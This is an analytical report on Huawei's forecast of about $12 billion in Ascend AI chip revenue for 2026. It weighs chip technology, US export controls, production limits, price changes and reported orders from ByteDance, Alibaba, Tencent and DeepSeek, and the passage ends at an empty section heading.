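# Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in Ascend AI chip revenue for 2026

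## Huawei, its Ascend chips and China's market for AI processors

Huawei Technologies is a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, smartphones and computers, based in Shenzhen. Since 2018 it has also sold AI processors under the name Ascend. In May 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from these processors that year. The main buyers are China's large internet companies. Until recently they bought most of their AI chips from Nvidia, the US company that leads the world market, but decisions by the US and Chinese governments have since pushed them towards domestic suppliers.

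### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, consists mostly of huge tables of numbers called weights. To process one token (a word or a piece of a word), the chip performs billions of multiplications and additions with these weights, using thousands of arithmetic units at the same time.

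During training, many linked chips process a vast body of text over weeks and adjust the model's weights until it predicts that text well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and users expect answers within seconds. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two stages of inference. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which resembles training and is usually limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. During decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed is the limit.

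Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put this in the form of the roofline model, a standard rule of computer architecture. The speed that a chip can reach is at most

min(P, B × I)

where P is its peak arithmetic speed in operations per second, B its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I the number of operations that the program performs for each byte it fetches. If I is smaller than P/B, faster arithmetic gains nothing.

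CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the best version of the Ascend 910B, an earlier Huawei chip, at 400 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its memory bandwidth is 1.6 trillion bytes per second, so P/B is 250 operations per byte. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads all 16 gigabytes and performs roughly 16 billion operations, about one per byte. The memory can supply the weights 100 times a second, which limits output to 100 tokens a second, although the arithmetic units alone could manage 25,000. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. However, each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip must also re-read for every token. For a version of Meta's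 Llama 3 with 140 gigabytes of weights, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 43 gigabytes for a single text of 128,000 tokens.

Two chips that compute equally fast can therefore suit different jobs. Huawei designed its 2026 generation around this difference. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to customers, Huawei's rotating chairman Xu (2025) said that the Ascend 950PR has cheaper, slower memory for prefill, while the 950DT combines the same silicon with faster memory for decode and training.

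To add up different chips, analysts mostly ignore memory and use the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak computing speed. The unit is convenient but can undervalue chips with fast memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts Nvidia's H20 as about 0.15 of an H100, but notes that the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 for inference.

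### From design to cluster

HiSilicon, a wholly owned Huawei subsidiary, designs the Ascend processors. Their main manufacturer is now Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies). SMIC prints many copies of the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and each copy becomes a die. CSET calculates that a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for 120 compute dies of the original Ascend 910, at 456 square millimetres each.

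The yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. It falls steeply as dies grow, since a larger die is more likely to have a defect. In the simplest model the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a die of 665 square millimetres has a yield of 26% and one of 400 square millimetres has a yield of 45%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. The dies in the Ascend 910C and the 950 are about these sizes, respectively, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Its analysts think Huawei shrank the die for this reason. A chip designer can also salvage a flawed die by switching off the bad parts. The 910B has 20 to 25 active computing cores, against 30 to 32 in its predecessor. CSET suspects that Huawei either switched off defective cores or deliberately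 made the die smaller.

The die needs memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies. According to Ma and Patterson, the latest generation moves about 2 terabytes a second per stack, 16 times as much as the first did in 2013. A packaging plant mounts the compute dies and the memory stacks on an interposer, a base with very dense wiring, and seals them into one package. A fault at this late step can waste every good part inside. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, in Tom's Hardware, describes die photographs of the original Ascend 910, which show a compute die, a separate die for input and output, four memory stacks and two dummy dies. The 910C joins two compute dies in a package.

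Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites JP Morgan analysts, who estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of its wafer at SMIC to completion, compared with about three for similar chips at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Orders that arrive in the second half of a year can therefore hardly raise that year's output.

Huawei sells the finished processors on cards that go into servers, and as complete systems. Its main large system, the SuperPoD or supernode, connects many Ascend processors with links so fast that they work as one machine. The 2025 version holds up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. Xu said Huawei had installed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers by September 2025, which would be about 115,000 processors if all the systems were full size. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, links up to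 8,192 processors, and a "SuperCluster" of these machines has more than 500,000, TechNode (2025) reported from the same event. Huawei's cloud business also rents out time on its SuperPoDs.

"Chip revenue" is an ambiguous term for Huawei because the same die brings in different sums depending on how it is sold. A customer may pay for a card, a server with its own general-purpose processors and power supplies, a whole SuperPoD with its cabinets and optical cables, or hours of use. Software adds little to the ambiguity, since Xu says Huawei plans to make its money from AI through hardware.

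### CUDA and CANN

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform. It sits between an AI program and the chip, and includes finely tuned routines that multiply tables of numbers, move data in and out of memory and coordinate many chips. Developers first wrote most AI code for CUDA. To switch a model built on it to another brand of processor, a company's engineers must adapt the code, replace routines that exist only for Nvidia's chips, and tune the result, often for months, with no guarantee of matching the old speed. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software alone can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware. Nvidia also benefits because the most demanding AI companies use its chips daily and find the faults.

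Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software is CANN, first released in 2018. Epoch AI judges CANN to be years behind. It reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In 2025 Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of the year so that outsiders could improve it. Tom's Hardware reports that CANN has more than four million developers, still far fewer than CUDA has.

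This obstacle seems to affect training more than inference. In September 2026, leading Chinese laboratories still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but relied more on domestic chips to run them, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times.

### Sanctions and the Ascend line to 2025

Huawei launched its first Ascend chip, the 310, in 2018 and the much larger 910 in 2019, both manufactured by TSMC. Huawei was already under US sanctions when the 910 launched. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, so anyone supplying them with goods subject to US export rules needed a licence. A year later the bureau extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with US technology, and TSMC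 had to stop producing chips for the company. The replacement, the SMIC-made 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. CSET considers the two-year delay a real setback caused by the controls, especially because a quarter of the 910B's advertised gain in speed came from a change in how Huawei counted.

The second set of US measures applied to China as a whole. On 7 October 2022 Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines to make them. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks these controls as the broadest of their kind in decades. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. A year later the US government barred those too, and Nvidia introduced the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory. In December 2024 the US added controls on high-bandwidth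 memory (HBM). *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, describes this sequence and adds that Huawei had got around the 2020 rule by ordering Ascend dies from TSMC through other design firms. The 910C, which Huawei deployed widely in 2025, relied considerably on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found compute dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

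Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips by April 2025, ChinaTalk estimated. That month the US government told Nvidia that it needed a special licence to sell them. In July Nvidia said it would resume deliveries after an agreement with the Trump administration (Caixin Global, 2025). China's internet regulator then questioned the company about security risks in the chip. In August the US Commerce Department began to issue licences on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, the South China Morning Post reported. Within days, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described notices in which Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government work. Because both governments had disrupted H20 sales within five months, a Chinese company planning a data centre had reason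 to want a domestic supplier, whatever it thought of the chips. In December 2025 President Trump also allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with a 25% surcharge, and both countries' 2026 rules grew out of that decision.

Huawei had published a plan to release a new generation of Ascend chips every year. The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth, and the 960 at the end of 2027. Cooter (2026) reported in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* that Huawei brought its next chip forward by nine months in September 2026.

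### Buyers and rivals

The most prominent buyers are Alibaba, which runs China's best-known online shops and a large cloud business; ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin; and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat. DeepSeek is much smaller, but it plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times.

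Huawei leads the Chinese chip developers, as ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) notes, though it has plenty of company. ChinaTalk's running totals, which its author pieced together from company reports and Epoch AI's data, give a rough sense of scale:

- Huawei itself had supplied about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, together some 700,000 H100-equivalents, or more than three quarters of all the domestic computing power in the count.
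- T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, came second with about 470,000 processors, most of them far weaker (some 70,000 H100-equivalents), which makes Alibaba both a customer and a competitor of Huawei.
- Cambricon, a specialist in AI chips, had sold about 170,000.
- Iluvatar CoreX had shipped about 53,000 by the middle of 2025.
- MetaX had shipped about 25,000 by roughly the same date.

Hygon, Enflame, Moore Threads, Biren and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, also sell AI processors. Converting any of their chips into H100-equivalents is uncertain because few outsiders have tested whether the chips reach their stated speeds.

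### The evidence on the forecast

To assess the $12 billion forecast, we need to know how much Chinese companies want to buy, how much Huawei can make, and why those companies are buying. Answering all three questions takes more than one kind of evidence.

- Orders and prices from unnamed sources speak to demand. An order is a wish to buy, and the buyer may cancel it or wait a year for delivery.
- Public statements and accounts can establish what Huawei and Nvidia sold in the past, as far as the companies break the figures down.
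- Specifications and measurements tell which jobs an Ascend processor can do, and how it compares with the Nvidia chip that a customer might otherwise choose.
- DeepSeek V4, a model released in April 2026 with support for Ascend, is a test of whether a leading model runs well on Huawei's hardware in practice.
- Engineering work on moving code from CUDA to CANN gives the cost of switching, in time and lost speed.
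- Models of SMIC's output and of memory supply put a ceiling on the number of processors that Huawei can deliver.
- Government rules determine which Nvidia chips a Chinese company may buy at all, and so how free its choice of Huawei is.
- Purchases made while Nvidia chips were on offer are the best guide to what buyers prefer.
- Market surveys estimate how sales divided among suppliers, usually some months after the fact.

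## The forecast and the arithmetic behind it

The Financial Times article *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reported on 1 May 2026 that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from its AI chips that year, up 60% from $7.5 billion in 2025. The newspaper cited two people "with knowledge of the matter" and did not say whether they worked for Huawei, a customer or a supplier. Huawei did not respond to its request for comment. The two people said the forecast was based on orders Huawei had already received, most of them for the Ascend 950PR, which had entered mass production in March. They added that the forecast could rise if Huawei expanded production faster than it projected.

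If higher output alone could raise revenue, as the remark about production suggests, Huawei must have had, or expected, more orders than it could fill. The $12 billion is then probably the value of what Huawei thought it could build and deliver in 2026.

No other outlet has independently confirmed the figure. Arámburo summarised the article for Reuters the same day in *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year*, noting that the agency could not immediately verify it. Later accounts mostly restate the original, sometimes loosely. National Technology News's *Huawei set to capture ‘largest share’ of China’s AI chip market* described the increase as "almost doubling". Tom's Hardware attributed the orders to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, among others, but the Financial Times named no buyers.

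Huawei's published total revenue is too broad a figure to check its AI chip revenue against. The company's revenue in 2025 was 880.9 billion yuan, or $127.5 billion, according to TrendForce's *Huawei 2025 R&D Spending Reaches Record 192.3B Yuan, 22% of Revenue* (2026). AI chip revenue of $7.5 billion would be about 6% of that, so it could grow by more than half without clearly affecting the total.

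### Orders, shipments and revenue

A buyer may still cancel an order, which becomes a shipment when the finished cards leave the supplier. Under the international accounting standards it follows, Huawei records revenue later, when control of the goods passes to the customer. Control of a batch of cards usually passes on delivery, but a SuperPoD contract may require Huawei to install the machine and the customer to test it first, which can take weeks or months. Until control passes, Huawei records any deposit as a liability.

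A forecast based on orders can therefore be too high even if demand holds up. Late shipments are a particular risk in 2026. In March, Reuters' *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* cited people familiar with the plans who expected full shipments of the 950PR to start only in the second half of the year. They said Huawei aimed to ship about 750,000 cards in 2026. Spread evenly from July to December, that would be 125,000 cards a month, worth about $1.1 billion at 60,000 yuan each. A one-month delay would push that much revenue into 2027 even if no buyer cancelled an order. Buyers who fear a shortage may also order more than they need, or order from several suppliers at once, and cut back when deliveries improve.

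The forecast could also prove too low. Revenue in 2026 would be higher if prices rose, or if Huawei received new orders and had the cards to fill them. The exchange rate also matters because Huawei keeps its accounts in yuan. Reuters' conversion of the 2025 results, published at the end of March 2026, implies about 6.91 yuan to the dollar, and its September conversions imply 6.71. If the forecast was about 83 billion yuan, the change in the rate alone would raise it from $12 billion to $12.4 billion.

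### The sum at early 2026 prices

Reuters' sources in March expected the standard 950PR card to cost around 50,000 yuan and a premium version with faster memory around 70,000. They did not say how many of each Huawei planned to ship, so the two prices set the limits of the sum:

750,000 × 50,000 yuan = 37.5 billion yuan, or about $5.2 billion

750,000 × 70,000 yuan = 52.5 billion yuan, or about $7.2 billion

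These dollar amounts use the March rate given in that report, about 7.25 yuan to the dollar. At September's rate, the same cards would be worth $5.6 billion to $7.8 billion. The 950PR alone falls short of $12 billion at either rate, and at the March rate the remaining $4.8 billion to $6.8 billion would have to come from other sources.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's 2025 flagship, is the obvious candidate to fill the gap, since Huawei continued to sell it. Reuters later put the price of a 910C board at about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026. At that price, Huawei would need to sell between 380,000 and 550,000 boards to close the gap. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei had enough stockpiled and smuggled memory to make about 430,000 during the year, within that range. If Huawei sold that many, the 950PR would make up 64% of the cards, in line with the Financial Times' statement that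 the 950PR accounted for most orders.

Huawei had earlier planned to make more 910Cs. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited people who said Huawei intended to make about 600,000 of them in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. Each 910C takes two dies, which would have left at most 400,000 for other Ascend chips. The 950PR also takes two dies, so 750,000 of them need 1.5 million. By March 2026, Huawei must have either raised its production target considerably or dropped many of the planned 910Cs.

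It is less clear who would buy so many of the older processor. Industry sources told Reuters that Huawei had struggled to persuade China's big private technology companies to adopt the 910C in large quantities. But Huawei did find customers for supernodes, which are whole systems built from the 910C. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that customers had more than 1,000 of them in place by September 2026, compared with about 300 that Huawei had announced a year earlier. If the 700 additional systems were full size, they contained about 270,000 processors.

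The boards in a full supernode would cost about $5 million at the start-of-year price, and the customer also pays for the rest of the machine. The Financial Times wrote of "revenues from its AI chips" and did not say whether the figure covered whole systems. If it did, the 750,000 950PRs could bring in $12 billion without any 910C sales, provided that the cards made up 43% to 60% of what customers paid for their servers.

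Other adjustments would lower the total. China levies a 13% value-added tax on such goods, which the seller passes on to the state and does not record as revenue. Reuters did not specify whether its prices include the tax. If they do, the cards' contribution falls from 37.5–52.5 billion yuan to 33.2–46.5 billion. Large buyers may negotiate discounts. Huawei also keeps some processors for its own cloud business, which rents them out over several years instead of selling them.

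These adjustments may explain why $12 billion looks low beside the highest estimates of output. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, close to the number Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch cites. Dividing $12 billion by 1.5 million gives $8,000 per processor, or about 55,000 yuan. That is less than the 60,000 yuan that Reuters later gave as the early 2026 price of the 950PR, the cheapest of the three main models. Selling 1.5 million cards to outside customers at list price would therefore bring in more than $12 billion, so Huawei probably expected to deliver fewer within the year, planned to keep some of them, or made a cautious forecast.

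### The 2025 base

The $7.5 billion figure for 2025 comes from the same two people, and there is the same doubt about how it is defined. It can be roughly checked against outside estimates of production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors that year. In May 2025, Mizuho Securities analyst Vijay Rakesh predicted that Huawei would ship 700,000, as TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported. At those volumes, $7.5 billion comes to between $9,400 and $10,700 per processor, or roughly 68,000 to 78,000 yuan at 7.25 to the dollar.

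That is a plausible average for a mix of 910C boards at about 90,000 yuan and cheaper, older models. It is too low to include much for servers and cabinets, which suggests that the Financial Times' sources meant the processors or cards alone. But this assumes that Huawei sold nearly everything it made. If outside customers bought only 600,000 processors, the average rises to $12,500, and some of the money could well have been for other equipment.

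Estimates of the 2025 product mix are even further apart. Bloomberg reported that Huawei would roughly double 910C output to 600,000, which implies about 300,000 chips in 2025, worth some $3.7 billion at 90,000 yuan each. Epoch AI assumed 610,000 over late 2024 and 2025, worth about $7.6 billion, when it estimated how much memory Huawei had used up. The 910C could account for all of the reported revenue on the higher count, but on the lower count half must have come from older processors or complete systems.

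Bernstein put the local supply of AI chips at $16 billion in 2025, according to Aigazine, which would give Huawei a 47% share. Morgan Stanley, in a forecast cited by the Financial Times, expected domestic suppliers to sell about $21 billion in 2026, of which $12 billion would be 57%. On these figures, the domestic industry would grow by $5 billion and Huawei by $4.5 billion, leaving almost no growth for its many rivals. Bernstein and Morgan Stanley probably define the market differently, so their figures are better evidence for the general size of the base than for any change in Huawei's share.

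### The sum after the price rises

Huawei does not appear to have revised the forecast since May, publicly or through leaks. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) still gave $12 billion in late July, but card prices rose sharply over the summer.

On 10 September Reuters reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan, up from roughly 60,000 at the start of the year, which is midway between the two prices it had reported in March. The 910C's price had risen from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000. Huawei had raised its indicated price for the 950DT, which was not yet on sale, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), an increase of 20% to 50% in two months depending on the contract. That implies July quotes of about 167,000 to 208,000 yuan. AInauten's *Huawei Lifted Prices for Its Best AI Chip By 60% This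 Summer* reports that Huawei had notified some clients of a larger increase.

Huawei did not comment on these reports. Reuters also listed Huawei's rival Cambricon among the companies raising prices. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had announced no increase and that investors should rely on its official disclosures, according to *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* on the Chinese news site 观察者网. This denial is narrow, because a supplier can quote higher prices in private talks without announcing them.

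Reuters' sources blamed the price increases on the worldwide shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The shortage explains the 950DT's increase well but the 950PR's less well, since Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory. AInauten's summary attributes the increases to demand exceeding supply. If Huawei is only passing on higher memory costs, its revenue will grow but its earnings may not.

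The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of 2026 production with Reuters' prices. All dollar amounts use September's exchange rate of 6.71 yuan to the dollar, so the two value columns differ only because of card prices.

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Price at start of year (yuan) | Value | Price in September (yuan) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 60,000 | $6.7 billion | 80,000 | $8.9 billion |
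| 910C | 430,000 | 90,000 | $5.8 billion | 110,000 | $7.0 billion |
| Both | 1,180,000 | | $12.5 billion | | $16.0 billion |
| 950DT | 320,000 | not reported | | 250,000 | $11.9 billion |

At start-of-year prices, the 950PR and 910C together come to $12.5 billion at September's exchange rate, or $11.5 billion at the rate Reuters used in March. Both totals are close to the forecast, so $12 billion is a reasonable figure for that many cards. They only weakly support the forecast itself, because the number of 910Cs is an outside estimate and several of the adjustments above could shift the total by a billion dollars or more.

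September's prices raise the value of the same 1.18 million cards by 28%, or $3.5 billion. Huawei will collect only part of this in 2026, because it delivered some cards before the increase and had probably agreed prices for many of the orders it held in April. If half of the year's cards sold at the old prices and half at the new, the total would be $14.2 billion. If every card sold at September's prices, Huawei could ship a quarter fewer than in the table and still reach $12 billion, so reaching that figure would not prove that it had met its production target.

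The 950DT is the largest unknown. At Reuters' price of 250,000 yuan, every 27,000 cards bring in $1 billion, and Epoch AI's full 320,000 would be worth nearly as much as the whole forecast. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000, little more than half of Reuters' figure. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) valued DeepSeek's 160,000 cards at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. Four days later, Reuters published a price that would make the same order worth almost $6 billion. A large customer might get a discount or have agreed its price earlier, or AsiaAI.FYI's figure may be out of date.

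Epoch AI calculated that the 950DT, at $20,000, would offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. The 950DT offers about half as much per dollar at the higher price of $37,255.

But little of the 950DT revenue is likely to arrive in 2026. The first cluster built on the processor started work only in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The project cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), which would have bought 4,000 cards at September's price if the owners had spent it all on cards.

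## Orders reported by unnamed sources: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek

The Financial Times did not name the buyers behind the $12 billion forecast, but other outlets have named ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. Almost everything known about their Ascend purchases comes from anonymous sources, and the companies have mostly not responded to requests for comment.

### ByteDance

In late 2025 TechNode reported that ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. TechNode took the story from the Chinese site Icsmart and did not say how many sources it had. The report attributed the plan to a shortage of computing power after deliveries of Nvidia's H20 stopped in April, and to fast-growing use of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine and its AI app Doubao. Regulators had just added a third reason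 in November, when, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*, they barred the company from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. The article also noted that ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese firm.

ByteDance alone would thus account for nearly half of Huawei's forecast. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's production plans. At 60,000 yuan a card, 40 billion yuan buys about 670,000 of the 750,000 950PRs Huawei planned to ship, leaving about 80,000 for all other customers. If the report was accurate, the sum must have included other Ascend models or whole servers, or Huawei has since supplied less than ByteDance wanted.

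The timing is also odd, because TechNode wrote that deliveries would begin soon, under a first order worth tens of billions of yuan. Huawei sent out samples of the 950PR only in January 2026, so any earlier delivery must have consisted of older chips, which the big private companies had been reluctant to buy in quantity. ByteDance may have budgeted the 40 billion yuan without choosing a chip model, in which case it could still change its spending plan after testing the 950PR.

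There is better evidence that ByteDance later received Ascend chips. In September 2026 three people told Reuters that Huawei was ByteDance's largest domestic supplier, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX. One of them said Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors for the year, partly by giving up units it had reserved for its own use. Reuters did not say whether its sources were ranking suppliers by units or by value. If they were ranking by units, ByteDance is getting more than 100,000 chips from Huawei, worth at least 6 billion yuan at early 2026 prices, a minimum far below 40 billion.

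### The tests and bulk orders of spring 2026

On 27 March, about two months after the samples went out, two people told Reuters that customer tests of the 950PR had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to place orders. They and a third person said technology companies intended to use the chip more widely than the 910C because it was more compatible with CUDA and responded faster. Reuters published no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests were. The sources said the 950PR had only slightly more raw computing power than the 910C, so the buyers seem to have changed their minds mainly because of software and response times.

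A week later, on 3 April, The Information's *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had now placed bulk orders for the 950PR, totalling hundreds of thousands of units. It cited five people with direct knowledge of the purchases, more than any other report on Ascend orders. The three companies wanted to offer DeepSeek's V4 model, then a few weeks from release, through their cloud services and to build it into their own applications. The same people said the chip's price had risen by 20% in recent weeks. That would raise the price Reuters reported in March from 50,000 yuan to 60,000.

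The Information did not say how much each company had ordered, and it gave only a vague total. At 60,000 yuan a card, 200,000 cards would bring Huawei 12 billion yuan ($1.8 billion), about a quarter of the revenue from selling its full target of 750,000. Either amount is compatible with the forecast. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) repeated The Information's account two days later but added no new evidence about the orders.

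### Alibaba

Alibaba's published capital spending gives an idea of what it can afford. It spent 67.8 billion yuan from April to June and 50.5 billion from July to September, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Together, that is about one and a half times Huawei's forecast for Ascend revenue in all of 2026.

Alibaba spent only part of that money on AI chips, and it gives no figure for Ascend. According to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), the company attributed the 60% year-on-year rise in its third-quarter capital spending to faster expansion of its computing capacity, more expensive chip components, more general-purpose processors for AI agents and the uneven timing of purchases. Because components became more expensive, Alibaba's spending probably rose faster than the number of chips it received.

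Alibaba's executives talk more about their own chips than about Huawei's. On the November earnings call, chief executive Eddie Wu said shipments of supernodes built on the M890, a processor from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, had grown steadily since August. T-Head's next chip, the V900, has three times the computing power and should enter mass production in early 2027. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (定焦One, 2026) reported that Wu also said Alibaba was already training its next Qwen models on T-Head hardware. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reported from the same call that the domestic share of Alibaba's computing would keep rising as T-Head's production grew.

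When Alibaba moves away from Nvidia, then, much of the money may stay inside the company. That threatens Huawei's later sales more than its 2026 revenue. 饶 reports that Wu expects T-Head's supply to expand mainly in 2027 and 2028. Alibaba therefore still had good reason to order the 950PR in the spring. Wu also warned that new rules on computing exports might lead Alibaba to cut its long-term data centre plans.

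### Tencent

Tencent's order is the least documented of the three. Apart from The Information's joint total, the main evidence is a Reuters story of 2 December, published by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). One source said Huawei was Tencent's largest domestic chip supplier in 2026 and would probably remain so in 2027. The story did not include the number of chips or the value of the order.

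After Washington tightened its rules on renting Nvidia computing abroad, Tencent was considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to domestic suppliers, according to unnamed sources. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips that year, one source said. Half of that sum would buy nearly 190,000 950PRs at September's price, but Huawei would have to share the money with other suppliers, including Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs. ByteDance also planned to spend more on chips of its own design while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the companies had settled the amounts, and the sources doubted that Chinese factories could meet the extra demand.

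Tencent's capital spending rose from 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion in the third, according to *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* (韦, 2026). The third-quarter figure roughly equals the $12 billion in revenue that Huawei expected from all its AI chips that year.

Tencent has also paid suppliers in advance. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Without prepayments for computing power it would have been positive 16.9 billion, which implies prepayments of about 86 billion yuan, or nearly $13 billion. Tencent counts them in its operating cash flow, whereas companies normally book advances on equipment as investment, so much of the money may have gone on rented capacity, including Nvidia machines. It is unknown how much reached Huawei, either directly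 or through a company that rents out Ascend clusters.

Tencent's executives have publicly praised domestic chips for inference but acknowledged a problem with training. Tencent executive James Mitchell said on the November earnings call that domestic chips were producing far more tokens than the company had anticipated a year earlier, and that it was still adding capacity from Chinese suppliers. President Martin Lau said the restrictions on advanced chips would affect training and might delay Tencent's next model, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). These remarks are consistent with the leaks, since the reported orders are mostly for an inference chip, but they do not confirm any particular purchase from Huawei.

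### DeepSeek's 160,000 processors

In early September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. Сизов (2026) relayed the article in Ukrainian in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the deal was confidential, which suggests that DeepSeek and Huawei had agreed on something. But TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) stressed that the timing and scale were still plans. The order would fill about 20 of Huawei's largest SuperPoDs, which hold 8,192 processors each.

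DeepSeek wants the chips for inference. One person said the company had no current plan to train models on them, although Huawei promotes the 950DT for training.

The order could take more than a year to fill. One source told Bloomberg that shortages of memory and other components would limit production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands in 2026. Huawei also has other customers and hopes to export a few. If it delivered the 160,000 chips evenly over twelve months from October, 40,000 would arrive in 2026, worth about $1.5 billion at September's price. The actual number is probably much lower, because the first 950DT cluster anywhere started work only in mid-November. The data centre may not be ready either. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* described a site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab that could begin partial operation in late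 2027 or early 2028.

The reported value of $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip, is doubtful. It is about 43% of September's card price. An earlier contract would not explain the gap, because DeepSeek would still have needed a 36% discount from the lowest price implied for July, when Huawei could not meet demand.

The number is also poorly sourced. It appears as an "estimated" value in AsiaAI.FYI, a newsletter that uses AI to draft its summaries and took this story from the Taiwanese site TechNews. Сизов's version of the Bloomberg article contains no dollar value. Someone probably multiplied 160,000 by an assumed price, perhaps that of the older 910C chip, which sold for about 110,000 yuan in September. Even at the lowest July price for the 950DT, the order would be worth about $4 billion.

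DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg, but it has said publicly that it is waiting for Huawei hardware. According to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), a shortage of high-end computing power limits how many requests V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's model, can serve, and the company expects to cut V4-Pro's price sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes arrive in volume. This is the closest any of the four buyers has come to openly confirming an Ascend purchase, though DeepSeek gave no quantity.

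### State-funded data centres

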